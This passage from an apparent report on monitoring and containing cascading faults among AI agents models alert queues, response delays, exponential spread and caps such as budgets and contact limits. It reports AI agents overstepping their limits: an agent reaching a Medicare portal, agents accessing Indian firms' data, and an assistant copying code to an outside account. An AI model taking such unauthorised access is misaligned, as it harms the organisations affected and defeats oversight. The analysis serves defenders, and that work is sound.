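- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Only about 1% of the alerts are real. If each takes five minutes to review, a day's alerts take 84 hours, more than ten people can do in eight-hour shifts. Even a perfect detection rate would add only one true alert every ten days. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000.

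Axelsson used similar figures for a small office network with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even with perfect detection, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 meant that only two thirds of alarms were real. At 1 in 1,000, counting ten records as one event, the office's single security officer would face 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson had no computer security experiments on how people cope with this, so he drew on research into power stations, paper mills and other plants. That research suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false.

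The 84-hour figure is based on someone reviewing every alert separately. If all ten harmful actions belong to one cascade, a monitor that groups alerts by agent or by supplier may present them as a single case, which will stand out among isolated false alarms. Grouping is therefore sensible, but it works only once several alerts have arrived, so it reduces the review work and lengthens the detection delay.

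### How review saturates

Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of multi-agent systems. This can happen well before an organisation has thousands of agents, as a simple queue shows.

A reviewer who needs five minutes per alert can deal with 12 an hour. If alerts arrive at random and some take longer than others, the standard formula for a queue with one server puts the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review at

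1 / (12 − a) hours,

where a is the number of alerts per hour. Suppose that each agent performs 1,000 actions an hour and that the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, so that each agent produces one false alert an hour. With 6 agents, an alert takes 10 minutes on average. With 11 agents it takes an hour. With 12 or more, the backlog grows for as long as the agents keep running, and the average wait has no upper limit. The review of each alert still takes only five minutes, and nearly all the rest is waiting.

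Each review may also take longer as the number of agents grows. To judge whether a payment is legitimate, the reviewer has to find out where the supplier's details came from, which can mean tracing them through several agents and files. Doubling a team from 6 agents to 12 raises the number of pairs that could have influenced each other from 15 to 66. A cascade adds to the delay because its alerts arrive in a burst while the harm is growing.

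An organisation can hire more reviewers, but it has to keep hiring in proportion to the number of agents. In The New Indian Express, Ravindran and Joshi argue that people still have to decide, intervene and investigate, so threats at machine speed call for more specialised teams. They also recommend using AI agents for defence. Automatic triage could shorten the queue, but it also makes errors, and a triage agent built on the same model as the agents it monitors might accept the same false statement.

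In a tightly controlled system where only one agent is active at a time, one person may be able to review every alert within minutes. Whether reviewers fall behind depends on the number of alerts each one receives, which an organisation can measure before it adds more agents.

### Delays recorded in 2026

The best-documented delay of 2026 began when an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a Services Australia portal. Services Australia is a government agency, and the portal holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that the government later presented to parliament. The table uses Australian time, which puts the access on 19 June, although Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated it to 18 June.

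| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a retrospective review | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the e-mail in a daily sweep of the inbox | 84 |
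| 14 September | Staff begin to check whether the weakness is real | 87 |
| 15 September | Services Australia reports the incident to the national cyber security centre | 88 |

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gives the date of the report to the cyber security centre. According to Information Age, the news reached the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the government's cyber security coordinators nine days after OpenAI's e-mail.

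OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, in a review of billions of agent runs, and at least 29 more to tell the agency by e-mail. Nobody read the e-mail for about 36 hours, and nobody began to verify it until after the weekend. None of these delays depended on how fast a detector could compute.

They do not measure L, however. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of continuing access, so the agent had apparently finished long before anyone noticed. The agency's response could not have reduced what the agent read on 19 June and could only shorten the time that the same weakness stayed open to others. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

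Anthropic and Google have also disclosed similar incidents to affected companies and governments in recent months, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*.

CERT-In's advisory of 15 October shows that an affected organisation may never detect an intrusion itself, which leaves no detection delay to measure. The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data* reports that the Indian organisations learned of the intrusions only after the developers had found them. The advisory does not name the organisations or the developers.

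AI companies found all the Australian and Indian cases in retrospective reviews, mostly of research, training and test runs. A business that monitors its own payment agents may notice trouble much sooner. But the sample leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, so the typical delay could equally be longer.

Attackers may now need less time to do harm. NDTV reports that in the criminal campaign CERT-In found through its own investigations, AI tools had cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours. A team that checks its inbox once a day could miss such an attack until it was over.

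Reporting rules do little to close this gap. Indian organisations have to report a cyber incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it. Ravindran and Joshi point out that this duty falls on the affected organisation, which may not know about the incident until long afterwards, and they want to extend it to the companies whose models reach outside systems. CERT-In's advisory recommends that developers monitor agents in real time and inform affected organisations promptly. It also advises organisations to keep their logs for at least 180 days. When staff at Services Australia opened OpenAI's e-mail, the access had happened 84 days earlier, and an organisation that deleted its logs after a month would have had no record of it.

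## When a cascade outruns the response

An alert is useful only if it leads to a halt while there is still harm to prevent. Engineers who protect buildings and computer networks have long compared the time needed to stop a threat with the time available. For a cascade, the comparison must also account for how fast the harm grows.

### Protection has to outlast detection and response

The security writer Winn Schwartau set out formulas for what he called time-based security in *Time-based security explained* (1998). His central condition is

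P > D + S,

where P is the time for which a protective measure holds an attacker up, D is the detection delay and S is the response delay. (Schwartau uses the letter R for the response, which would clash with the reproduction number.) The right-hand side is L, the time to stop.

In Schwartau's example, robbers break the window of a jewellery shop. The alarm takes one second, and the robbers expect the police to take two minutes to handle the call and drive there. If the window offers no resistance, P is zero and the shop is exposed for 121 seconds. Glass that withstood a hammer for three minutes would satisfy the condition. In the purchasing company, nothing delayed the first false payment, so P was zero and the exposure lasted 59 minutes.

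Schwartau wanted defenders to detect and react faster so that they could rely less on protection, whose strength he considered unmeasurable. His objection is fair for a firewall of unknown quality, but weaker for a spending limit, because anyone can state its protection in euros.

Physical security adds a refinement called timely detection. According to *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook, only the delay after the first point of detection counts, and it should generally equal the guards' response time. Suppose a thief needs ten minutes to get through a fence and two to get through a door, and the guards need five minutes to arrive. If the sensor is on the door, the guards arrive three minutes too late, but if it is on the fence, they have seven minutes to spare. Likewise, a difficult login gives defenders no extra time to stop a hostile agent if the monitor reacts only to what the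 agent does after logging in.

Even immediate detection can achieve little. In February 2014, a pilot hijacked his own aircraft, Ethiopian Airlines flight 702, and ground control learned of it during the flight. He landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss escort, because the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

### The size of a cascade at the halt

Schwartau's condition can only be met or missed. An organisation that misses it by a minute may lose very little or nearly everything, depending on how fast the harm grows.

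If a cascade starts with one agent and doubles every d, it has doubled L/d times by the halt. The number of compromised agents is then

N = 2^(L/d).

The doubling time d follows from the reproduction number and the generation time, as shown earlier. The formula holds only until clean agents start to become scarce.

| Time to stop (L) | Doubling time (d) | Compromised agents at the halt | The same if L is halved |
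|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 32 | 6 |
| 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 1,024 | 32 |
| 6 hours | 1 day | 1.2 | 1.1 |

A six-hour response is 72 times slower than a five-minute one, but it is fast enough for a cascade that takes a day to double. If the cascade starts with one compromised agent, an average of about 1.2 agents would be compromised after six hours, so in most cases the halt would come before the first agent had compromised another.

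Halving L reduces the number of compromised agents to its square root, which is a huge reduction in the second row and almost none in the third. Doubling d has the same effect, so slowing the spread, for example by throttling connections, helps as much as responding faster. A cascade stays below ten agents only if L is under 3.3 doubling times, which is 100 seconds if d is 30 seconds and more than three days if d is a day.

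If each compromised agent does harm at a constant rate h, the total harm by the time of the halt is

h × d × (2^(L/d) − 1) / ln 2.

With L at 5 minutes and d at 30 seconds, this comes to 738 agent-minutes of harm, compared with 5 for a single agent that compromises no others. About half of the harm occurs in the last 30 seconds.

CASPIAN, the cascade detector described earlier, confirmed attacks about 30 to 80 seconds after they began. A cascade that doubled every 30 seconds would have compromised two to six agents by then. If a person took another five minutes to halt it, that number would grow by a factor of 1,024, provided there were enough agents to compromise. Detecting the attack instantly would therefore reduce the final number by a factor of six at most, while halting the cascade automatically upon detection would reduce it about a thousandfold.

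### What a quiet detector costs

As shown earlier, even the best detector needs about ln(γ)/I observations, where γ is the mean number between false alarms and I the information in each. Suppose that the cascade grows by a factor of e^λ from one observation to the next. Its size at the alarm is then about

e^(λ × ln(γ)/I) = γ^(λ/I).

With the earlier figures of γ = 10,000 and I = 0.5, the delay is about 18 observations. If λ is 0.1, the cascade grows by about 10% per observation and has compromised about 6 agents by the time of the alarm. If λ is 0.5, the same detector takes equally long, but the cascade grows by 65% per observation and has compromised 10,000 agents by then.

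The cascade keeps growing during the nine extra observations needed to make false alarms a hundred times rarer. It grows about a hundredfold in that time if λ = 0.5, but only by a factor of 2.5 if λ = 0.1, in which case the detector with fewer false alarms may well be worth having.

The cascade also keeps growing between the alarm and the halt. If observations arrive once a second and the halt comes a minute after the alarm, even the slower cascade grows another 400-fold, from 6 agents to about 2,500.

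These estimates are rough because they treat the delay as fixed and the signal as constant. Delays vary, which raises the average damage. Suppose a cascade starts with one compromised agent and doubles every minute, and a team takes two minutes to stop it half the time and eight minutes the other half. The cascade ends with 4 compromised agents in the first case and 256 in the second, an average of 130. If the team always took five minutes, it would end with 32. An organisation that knows only its mean response time will therefore underestimate its mean loss, since most of the damage occurs on nights and weekends, when nobody responds quickly.

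A signal that strengthens as the cascade grows has the opposite effect. If each compromised agent supplies its own evidence and the monitor can add it all up, the total after t observations is about I × (e^(λt) − 1)/λ. The alarm comes when this reaches ln(γ), at which point the cascade has compromised about

1 + λ × ln(γ)/I

agents. With λ = 0.5 that is about 10 instead of 10,000. This is a best case, because the monitor would have to know which agents' evidence to combine. Adding up the records of a thousand agents when only ten are compromised also adds the random variation of the other 990. Still, the difference is a strong reason to monitor agents together and not one at a time.

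### Spread, steady loss and single acts

Much of the harm agents cause does not spread. The benefit an organisation gets from faster detection depends on which of three patterns the harm follows.

| Kind of harm | Loss at the halt | Gain from halving L | Detection alone is enough if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential spread | Grows with 2^(L/d) | Reduces the number of compromised agents to its square root | L is well below d |
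| Steady loss | h × L | Halves the loss | The organisation can afford h × L |
| Single irreversible act | All of it, unless the halt comes before the act | Nothing, unless the halt now comes before the act | A recognisable sign comes more than L before the act |

A purchasing department that pays a false supplier €400 every two minutes loses €12,000 in 59 minutes and €6,000 in half that time. Stopping the payments a minute sooner saves €200 on average, however long they have been running. In an exponential cascade, losses accelerate, so stopping a minute sooner saves far more late in the cascade than early on.

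When an agent e-mails a customer list to a stranger, the harm is done immediately. L is measured from the first harmful act, so even a response with a very short L comes too late. A monitor can help only if it detects the preparation. If the agent needs 20 minutes of searching through folders to find the list, and the company can notice and stop the search within 15, detection is enough. If the first sign is the e-mail itself, only a control that acts before the message is sent can prevent the loss.

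A cascade can also combine these patterns. If each compromised agent leaks one confidential file, no response can recover the first file, but a faster response still protects the files of agents that the cascade has not reached. Responders have more time when the harm is reversible. If the bank can recall transfers until the end of the day, the purchasing company has until then to notice the false supplier, however fast the payments go out.

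### Reaction times against internet worms

Computer worms provide a real test of these formulas. SQL Slammer began to spread on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. IT World Canada's *Slammer was fastest spreading worm yet* reports that Slammer infected about 75,000 machines, and that Code Red, a 2001 worm, had a doubling time of 37 minutes.

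At its initial speed, Slammer would have reached 75,000 machines in about 16 doublings, or 2 minutes and 20 seconds. The actual spread took longer because growth slowed. Defenders would have had about 80 seconds to notice the worm, understand it and block it across the internet before it reached 1% of those machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, describes human response as ineffective and the worm's payload as benign, so the damage came from the disruption it caused as it spread.

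An automatic response could have been faster, and some of the same researchers had already studied how fast it would need to be. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated a worm modelled on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. The paper's "reaction time" covers detecting the worm, informing every participant in the defence and activating the block, so it corresponds closely to L. The study counted a defence as completely effective if, in 95% of outbreaks, it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

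How quickly the response had to work depended heavily on what it blocked. Blacklisting, which blocks each infected machine by its address, had to work within 20 minutes. Content filtering, which blocks the worm's recognisable code wherever it comes from, could take up to two hours.

An infected machine in the simulation took about 20 minutes on average to find its next victim. Blacklisting infected machines faster than that keeps the reproduction number below 1, so the outbreak dies out. Content filtering has to succeed only once, because the first infection provides the information needed to block all later ones. The simulated worm doubled about every 14 minutes, so an average outbreak would have infected roughly 400 machines after two hours, or 0.1% of the total. That low average leaves a margin for outbreaks that happen to spread faster early on. After four hours without any defence, the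 worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but more than 80% in the worst 5% of outbreaks.

Revoking the credentials of compromised agents one by one is a form of blacklisting, and it has to reach each agent before that agent passes the fault on. If agents answer one another every 30 seconds, that leaves less than 30 seconds. Blocking a hostile message throughout the system resembles content filtering and allows more time, but only if the message stays recognisable. Moore and colleagues note that a worm that keeps changing form could need a new signature for every infected machine, and filtering would then work no better than blacklisting. Language models routinely reword what they pass on, so this problem may be common among agents.

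Faster worms left less time to respond. At 100 attempts a second, defenders had to react within 3 minutes with blacklisting, or 18 minutes with filtering, to keep infections to 10% of machines. At 1,000 attempts a second, they had to react within 2 minutes even with filtering. These figures assume that every machine takes part in the defence.

When coverage was incomplete, reacting faster stopped helping beyond a certain point. In one simulation, the 100 best-connected networks filtered all their traffic, which covered 99.7% of paths between networks and 98.9% of paths between vulnerable machines. A worm making 100 attempts a second still infected at least 18% of machines within a day through the unfiltered paths, even when the defence reacted in under a second. An attack could spread among agents in the same way through a shared file that no monitor covers.

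Defenders of multi-agent systems can still compare their response time with the cascade's generation time when they isolate agents one at a time, and with its doubling time when they can stop the whole spread at once. Code Red's exact timings do not apply to agents, because the worm tried random addresses and nearly always missed, while a compromised agent usually has a few contacts that are fairly likely to accept its messages.

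### Five minutes from a search to stolen data

On 5 November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers whose AI agents searched public code for exposed application credentials, then used them to act inside the organisations that owned the credentials. In one case, Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) reports, an agent took five minutes to get from the search to the theft of data from a cloud service that stores secrets. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) counts the five minutes from the start of the search to the start of the extraction. When some of the agent's requests failed, it corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later, without human help.

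The victim had less than five minutes to react. The search was on a public site, so the victim's monitors would presumably have detected nothing until the agent signed in. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes a hypothetical security team that meets its target of acknowledging every alert within five minutes, but the data may still be gone by the time an analyst starts to investigate.

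Both Infobae and Eurasia Review stress that this is one observed case, not an average. The five minutes measure the attacker's speed, not the defenders', so they can't be used to estimate L. They can't be used to estimate a doubling time either, because the case involved an intrusion by an agent, not a fault that spread from one agent to another. The case is closest to the single irreversible act, with a few minutes of preparation beforehand.

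Eurasia Review concludes that the service holding the data should refuse any request outside the requester's assignment, without first checking whether the requester is a criminal. In its example, a software vendor that is allowed to read one customer's engineering drawings asks for another customer's. Microsoft's case is harder because the agent signed in with genuine credentials, so a permission check would have stopped only what those credentials did not allow. Infobae notes that what the attacker can reach depends on the permissions of the compromised application.

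Other cases from 2026 vary widely in speed. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data* covers an intrusion at an internet provider that Microsoft described on 1 December. The attackers queried subscriber records seven minutes after the first detected activity and had reached three more servers within 13 minutes. Growth from one server to four in that time would mean doubling about every 6.5 minutes, but four servers are far too few to establish a growth rate. Microsoft concluded that an AI tool assisted parts of the operation but found no proof that it ran autonomously throughout.

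According to Help Net Security, the FBI reported that some intrusions with the tool used in the five-minute case went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In July, *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on a lone attacker who used AI to complete in 72 hours what would otherwise have taken weeks. Quick successes are also more newsworthy than failures, but Eurasia Review mentions a campaign against universities in East Asia in which some extended attempts failed.

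Speed can also give an attacker away. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* notes that such attacks can leave bursts of activity, and Microsoft's researchers found that rapid adaptation and duplicated effort left a large footprint at the internet provider. A burst produces more observations, and probably more information, per minute, so the detection delay may shrink as the attack gets faster. The response delay does not shrink as long as people have to carry out the response. The purchasing company's 40-minute delay would be far too long to stop a five-minute theft, but it would leave time to prevent most of a 72-hour attack if the alert came early.

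## Caps that limit damage without recognising an attack

A cap limits how much harm an agent can do before a response arrives, though it does not speed up the response. Some caps limit the loss even if nobody ever responds. A cap's guarantee depends on the quantity it limits.

| Cap | Guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | The agent takes at most so many actions in a given time | The loss grows until someone stops the agent |
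| Total budget | The final loss stays within the budget | The whole budget may go in seconds |
| Value per action | No single action costs more than a fixed amount | The agent can repeat the action |
| Permissions | Actions outside the permitted set have no effect | Any harm that permitted actions can do |
| Contacts | The agent reaches at most so many others | What it sends them |
| Sub-agents | The agent starts at most so many helpers | What each helper does |
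| Lifetime | The agent or its credential stops working at a set time | Everything that happens before then |

Few of these caps limit the total loss on their own, so most of the useful guarantees come from combining two or three. With a limit of $50 per action, an agent that can act a million times could still lose $50 million. A limit of 20 actions doesn't help much if one action can empty the bank account.

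### How much a rate cap lets through

Engineers often build a rate cap as a token bucket. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r new ones per minute until it is full. Each action uses one token, and an agent has to wait when the bucket is empty. An agent that has been idle can therefore act b times in quick succession, but after that it can act only r times per minute.

The limit follows from counting tokens. At the start of any period there are at most b in the bucket, and in the next t minutes at most rt arrive. The agent can't use more tokens than that, so it takes at most b + rt actions. If no action can cost more than v, the loss by time t is at most

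v × (b + rt).

If a token bucket allows a burst of 20 actions (b = 20), refills at one action a minute (r = 1) and each action can cost at most $50 (v = $50), an agent can take at most 80 actions in an hour, at a total cost of at most $4,000. This limit doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, so it holds for a model that makes mistakes and for an attacker who knows the exact settings, provided that every costly action has to go through the bucket.

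The same settings allow a loss of $73,000 in a day and $505,000 in a week. A rate cap therefore slows the loss, but someone still has to stop the agent. If stopping it takes time L, the loss is at most v × (b + rL), and a company can set the cap according to the loss it can afford. Suppose it can afford $2,000, no action can cost more than $50 and it needs an hour to stop an agent. It can then allow 40 actions in that hour, for instance a burst of 10 and one more every two minutes. If it learns to stop agents in half an hour, it can double the rate to one a minute without risking more money.

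A rate cap limits the total damage if the agent's access also expires. If the agent's credential in the first example expires after 15 minutes, the agent can take at most 35 actions and lose at most $1,750. This limit holds only if the agent can't renew the credential itself.

A simple counter that resets at a fixed time can let through more than its limit in a short period around the reset. The purchasing company's gateway allows a new supplier €2,000 a day. If the false payments start at 23:50, five go through before midnight and five more from 0:00, so the supplier collects €4,000 in 18 minutes. A token bucket has no fixed reset, but the maximum loss calculation has to include its burst allowance.

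### Total budgets and a runaway accounting agent

A total budget caps the loss at a fixed amount, however long the agent keeps running. In 2026, Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, described a case in which a budget would have greatly reduced the loss. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop with no attacker involved. It made more than 15,000 calls to other software in less than an hour, which cost about $50,000.

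Each call cost about $3.33 on average. A $500 budget, 1% of the final bill, would have run out after about 150 calls, or within 36 seconds at an even pace. A rate cap of one call per second, with no allowance for bursts, would have helped less, because it would still have permitted 3,600 calls in an hour, at a cost of about $12,000.

The article does not give the pace of the calls or what the agent normally spent. If the loop started slowly, the budget would have lasted longer than 36 seconds, but the bill would still have stopped at about $500. If the agent's legitimate work sometimes cost $600 a day, the company would have needed a higher budget. The loop also disrupted business transactions, and a budget doesn't limit that kind of harm. The budget might have added to the disruption, because an accounting agent that has used up its budget can't do its accounting.

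The final loss can slightly exceed the budget because some calls are still running when the budget runs out. If the gateway learns a call's cost only when the call ends, 20 running calls would add about $67 at Mandiant's average price. The gateway can prevent this by reserving each call's maximum cost before letting it through and returning the unused part afterwards. Old data are a bigger problem, because a budget that relied on billing figures from an hour earlier would have let the entire loop run.

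### One shared budget or a hundred separate ones

The limit of $4,000 an hour applies to one bucket. If a company gives each of its 100 agents its own bucket with the same settings, a cascade that compromises all of them can cost it 100 × $4,000 = $400,000 in an hour without any agent exceeding its limit. Each newly compromised agent also starts with a full bucket, so it can lose $1,000 immediately.

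If all 100 agents draw on one shared bucket, the maximum loss stays at $4,000 however many of them the cascade reaches. But the agents then have only 80 actions an hour between them for legitimate work. If each needs ten an hour on average, the company has to allow about 1,000 in total, which raises the maximum loss to roughly $50,000, still an eighth of the loss under separate buckets. A shared bucket can be smaller than the separate ones combined because it only has to cover the group's busiest hour, not every agent's busiest hour at once.

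A shared bucket also lets one runaway agent use up all the tokens, which stops the other 99 agents from acting. A company can avoid this by limiting each agent as well. If each agent may take at most 80 actions an hour and all of them together at most 1,000, one runaway agent costs at most $4,000 and leaves most of the shared allowance to the others.

Sub-agents multiply separate budgets in the same way. If every agent, including sub-agents, may start five more, three levels of sub-agents bring the total to 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. With a bucket each, they can lose $624,000 in an hour. A limit on sub-agents must therefore cap either the total number in the tree or both the number per agent and the number of levels. If sub-agents instead spend from the budget of the agent that started them, their number no longer affects the maximum loss.

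A shared budget needs someone who can enforce it. Reid and colleagues use the term "singular governance" for systems in which one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system alone. When agents from several organisations share an environment, no single organisation can do that, and open environments have no central authority. The purchasing company can't set a budget for its suppliers' agents, but it can limit payments from its own bank account, regardless of whose agent requests them.

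Network engineers have long protected shared resources in a similar way. *On Defending Against Distributed Denial-of-service Attacks with Server-centric Router Throttles* (Yau, Liang and Lui, 2001) proposes that an overloaded server should limit the rate at which selected upstream routers forward traffic to it. These limits apply only once the server is under stress, so unlike a true cap, they depend on someone or something detecting the overload.

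### Keeping R below 1 by limiting contacts

Budgets limit the harm that compromised agents do, while contact limits reduce the number of agents that become compromised. If each agent may contact three others, and each contact has a 30% chance of accepting the fault, then a compromised agent passes the fault to an average of R = 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 others. The expected total, including the first agent, is then 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, even in a population of a million.

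| Contacts per agent | R with one message to each contact | Expected total | R with three messages to each contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 1.2 | No fixed limit | 2.63 |

A fourth contact takes R above 1, and a large cascade becomes possible. Repeated messages to each contact have the same effect. If a contact has a 30% chance of accepting each message, independently of the others, it has a 66% chance of accepting at least one of three. Real models may refuse the third message for the same reason as the first, but a company can't count on that. A limit on contacts should come with a limit on messages to each contact.

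The total of 10 is an average. In about a third of cases the first agent compromises nobody, while some cascades grow to several times the average size. The calculation also overestimates the spread if contacts are mutual, because one of each later agent's three contacts is the agent that compromised it. Later agents then have only two new contacts each, which gives an R of 0.6.

A similar idea exists for computer worms, and it doesn't require knowing which machines are infected. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) studies worms that find victims by trying random internet addresses. If p is the chance that a random address belongs to a vulnerable machine, and each machine may contact at most M different addresses, one infected machine infects Mp others on average. The worm is certain to die out if M is no more than 1/p.

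For Code Red, with about 360,000 vulnerable machines among 2³² possible addresses, 1/p is about 11,930. Sellke and colleagues calculate that a limit of 10,000 addresses per machine would have given a 99% probability of keeping infections below 360 machines, about 0.1% of those vulnerable. The limit would apply over weeks or months, and traffic records from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested that it would rarely interfere with normal work.

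Limits on agents must be much lower, because an agent's contacts are far more likely to accept a message than a random address is to be vulnerable. At an acceptance rate of 30%, the corresponding limit is three contacts. The most compliant model in *AgentWorm* accepted 84%, which would reduce the limit to one. That is too strict for many teams of agents, and reducing the chance of acceptance may be easier than reducing the number of contacts.

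Averages are also misleading if one agent has many more contacts than the rest, like the coordinators in some of the teams that Xie and colleagues tested. A limit of three contacts would slow an error that starts with the coordinator, but would also keep the coordinator from doing its job. Capping the coordinator's spending or permissions is more practical than capping its contacts.

### The virus throttle

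The best-tested rate cap against self-spreading software comes from Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol. Williamson observed in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) that an infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one makes new connections more slowly and mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently. He proposed limiting the rate of connections to new machines only.

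*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a throttle that keeps a list of the five machines contacted most recently and lets connections to them through at once. A connection to any other machine joins a queue if the list is full, and the throttle releases one destination from the queue per second. If a legitimate program contacts many new machines at once, the throttle delays its connections but does not refuse them, so a mistake does little harm.

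The throttle also blocks all further connections from a machine once 100 are waiting. In the developers' tests, this stopped the Nimda worm in a quarter of a second, after one connection had gone out. A test worm that tried 20 connections a second took 5.4 seconds to stop and made five connections first. A version of the throttle for a different network protocol stopped Slammer in 0.02 seconds.

These times measure the cut-off, which is an automatic halt triggered by a monitored quantity, so it is not strictly a cap. The rate limit alone would have let Nimda continue at one new connection a second. The cut-off also takes longer to trigger for slower worms. If a worm tries s new connections a second, the queue grows by s − 1 a second and reaches 100 after about 100/(s − 1) seconds. That is about 5 seconds for s = 20, which fits the measurement, and 100 seconds for s = 2. The queue never fills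 if the worm tries only one new connection a second.

Under Williamson's throttle, a worm that contacts one new address per second can still reach 86,400 addresses in a day. At that rate, a worm like Code Red, which finds a victim about once in 11,930 attempts, would infect about seven new machines per day from each infected machine. The throttle would slow such a worm but leave R, the average number of machines each infected machine infects, far above 1, whereas the limit of 10,000 addresses that Sellke and colleagues proposed would make the worm die out. Sellke and colleagues also argue that rate limits work against fast worms but not against slow ones. In a later article, Williamson wrote that throttling cannot stop a virus but can slow and contain it until slower, more definite measures are ready.

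The delay a cap imposes is most useful where detection is good but not instant. In *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, Jung, Schechter and Berger (2004) point out that a fast worm may have targeted thousands of machines by the time a detector flags its host for quarantine. They therefore combined their detector with a limit on new connections.

In early trials on researchers' own machines, Twycross and Williamson received no complaints about slow connections. When they replayed a large amount of recorded office traffic through a simulated throttle, it flagged none of it as a worm. These preliminary results came from the laboratory that invented the throttle, and they describe office computers in 2003. A legitimate search agent may open fifty unfamiliar websites in a minute, so anyone who wants to throttle agents needs new measurements of their normal behaviour.

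### When only some machines have the cap

Twycross and Williamson also released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 machines and varied how many had a throttle. They repeated each experiment ten times.

| Machines with a throttle | Spread of Nimda | Worm traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 16 machines in just over 20 minutes | Unchanged |
| 25% | All 16 machines in slightly less time | About a quarter lower |
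| 50% | All 16 machines in slightly less time | More than half lower |
| 75% | About half of the machines in the same time | About 90% lower |
| All | No spread | None |

Throttling half of the machines more than halved the traffic but did not slow the infection. The worm spread slightly faster, but this is probably random variation, since it is hard to see how a throttle could speed it up.

Brumley, Liu and colleagues (2005), in *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies*, reached a similar conclusion for the whole internet. Throttled machines hardly pass the worm on, but the others still spread it at full speed. If a share α of machines is throttled, the worm spreads about 1/(1 − α) times more slowly, which is a factor of 2 if half are throttled and only 10 if 90% are. Brumley and colleagues consider this a fundamental weakness and recommend other defences.

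Their verdict is a little harsh when a response is already on its way, because a cascade spreading at half the speed doubles only half as many times before the response stops it. If nothing stops it, slower spread only delays the same result.

Brumley and colleagues also note that machine owners have little reason to install throttles. A throttle restricts what leaves a machine, so it doesn't make that machine any less likely to catch the worm. This hardly matters within one company, where the same management accepts the slowdown and gets the benefit, but it may matter a great deal between companies, because each would have to slow down its own agents mainly for the benefit of the others.

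A limit at a point that all traffic must pass through avoids the problem of partial coverage. Sellke and colleagues mention a study by Wong and others that compared rate limits on individual machines, local networks and the internet's core routers. For agents, the equivalent of a core router is a gateway that every message or payment must go through. A limit there covers all of a company's agents, including new ones that the security team doesn't know about.

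### Where caps fail

The most common weakness of these caps is probably their size. A cap that never blocks honest work has to be high enough for the busiest hour, and the busier that hour is, the more damage the cap allows. If the purchasing company normally pays 20 invoices an hour but 300 an hour on the last day of the month, a limit of 300 allows fifteen times the normal traffic on every other day. The company could raise the limit only on the last day, but an attacker could then make up to 300 payments an hour that day.

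A lower limit delays legitimate bursts of requests. With the earlier settings of b = 20 and r = 1 a minute, a batch of 80 payments takes an hour to clear. That delay is harmless for an agent that orders office supplies but unacceptable for one that orders blood for a hospital. Delaying requests, as the virus throttle does, usually does less harm than refusing them, but some requests are useless if they arrive late.

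Counting a better quantity can ease this conflict. Wong, Bielski and colleagues (2005) compared several rate limits for worms and found that those based on DNS, which translates website names into addresses, made substantially fewer errors than those based on other traffic statistics. Worms that try random addresses don't need to look up names, while ordinary users do so all the time. The purchasing company could likewise limit the number of new suppliers instead of the number of payments. Honest agents pay hundreds of invoices a month but may need only two or three new suppliers, so a strict limit on them would rarely block anything legitimate.

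Caps also fail when harm comes through a channel they don't count. The main version of the virus throttle examined only TCP connections, one of the internet's two common ways of sending data. Slammer used the other, UDP, so Twycross and Williamson needed a separate version to stop it, and others for e-mail. Permissions can have the same gap. In one of Mandiant's security tests, an internal assistant copied sensitive code to an outside account on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The company had approved the whole website as a destination, rather than only its own account there.

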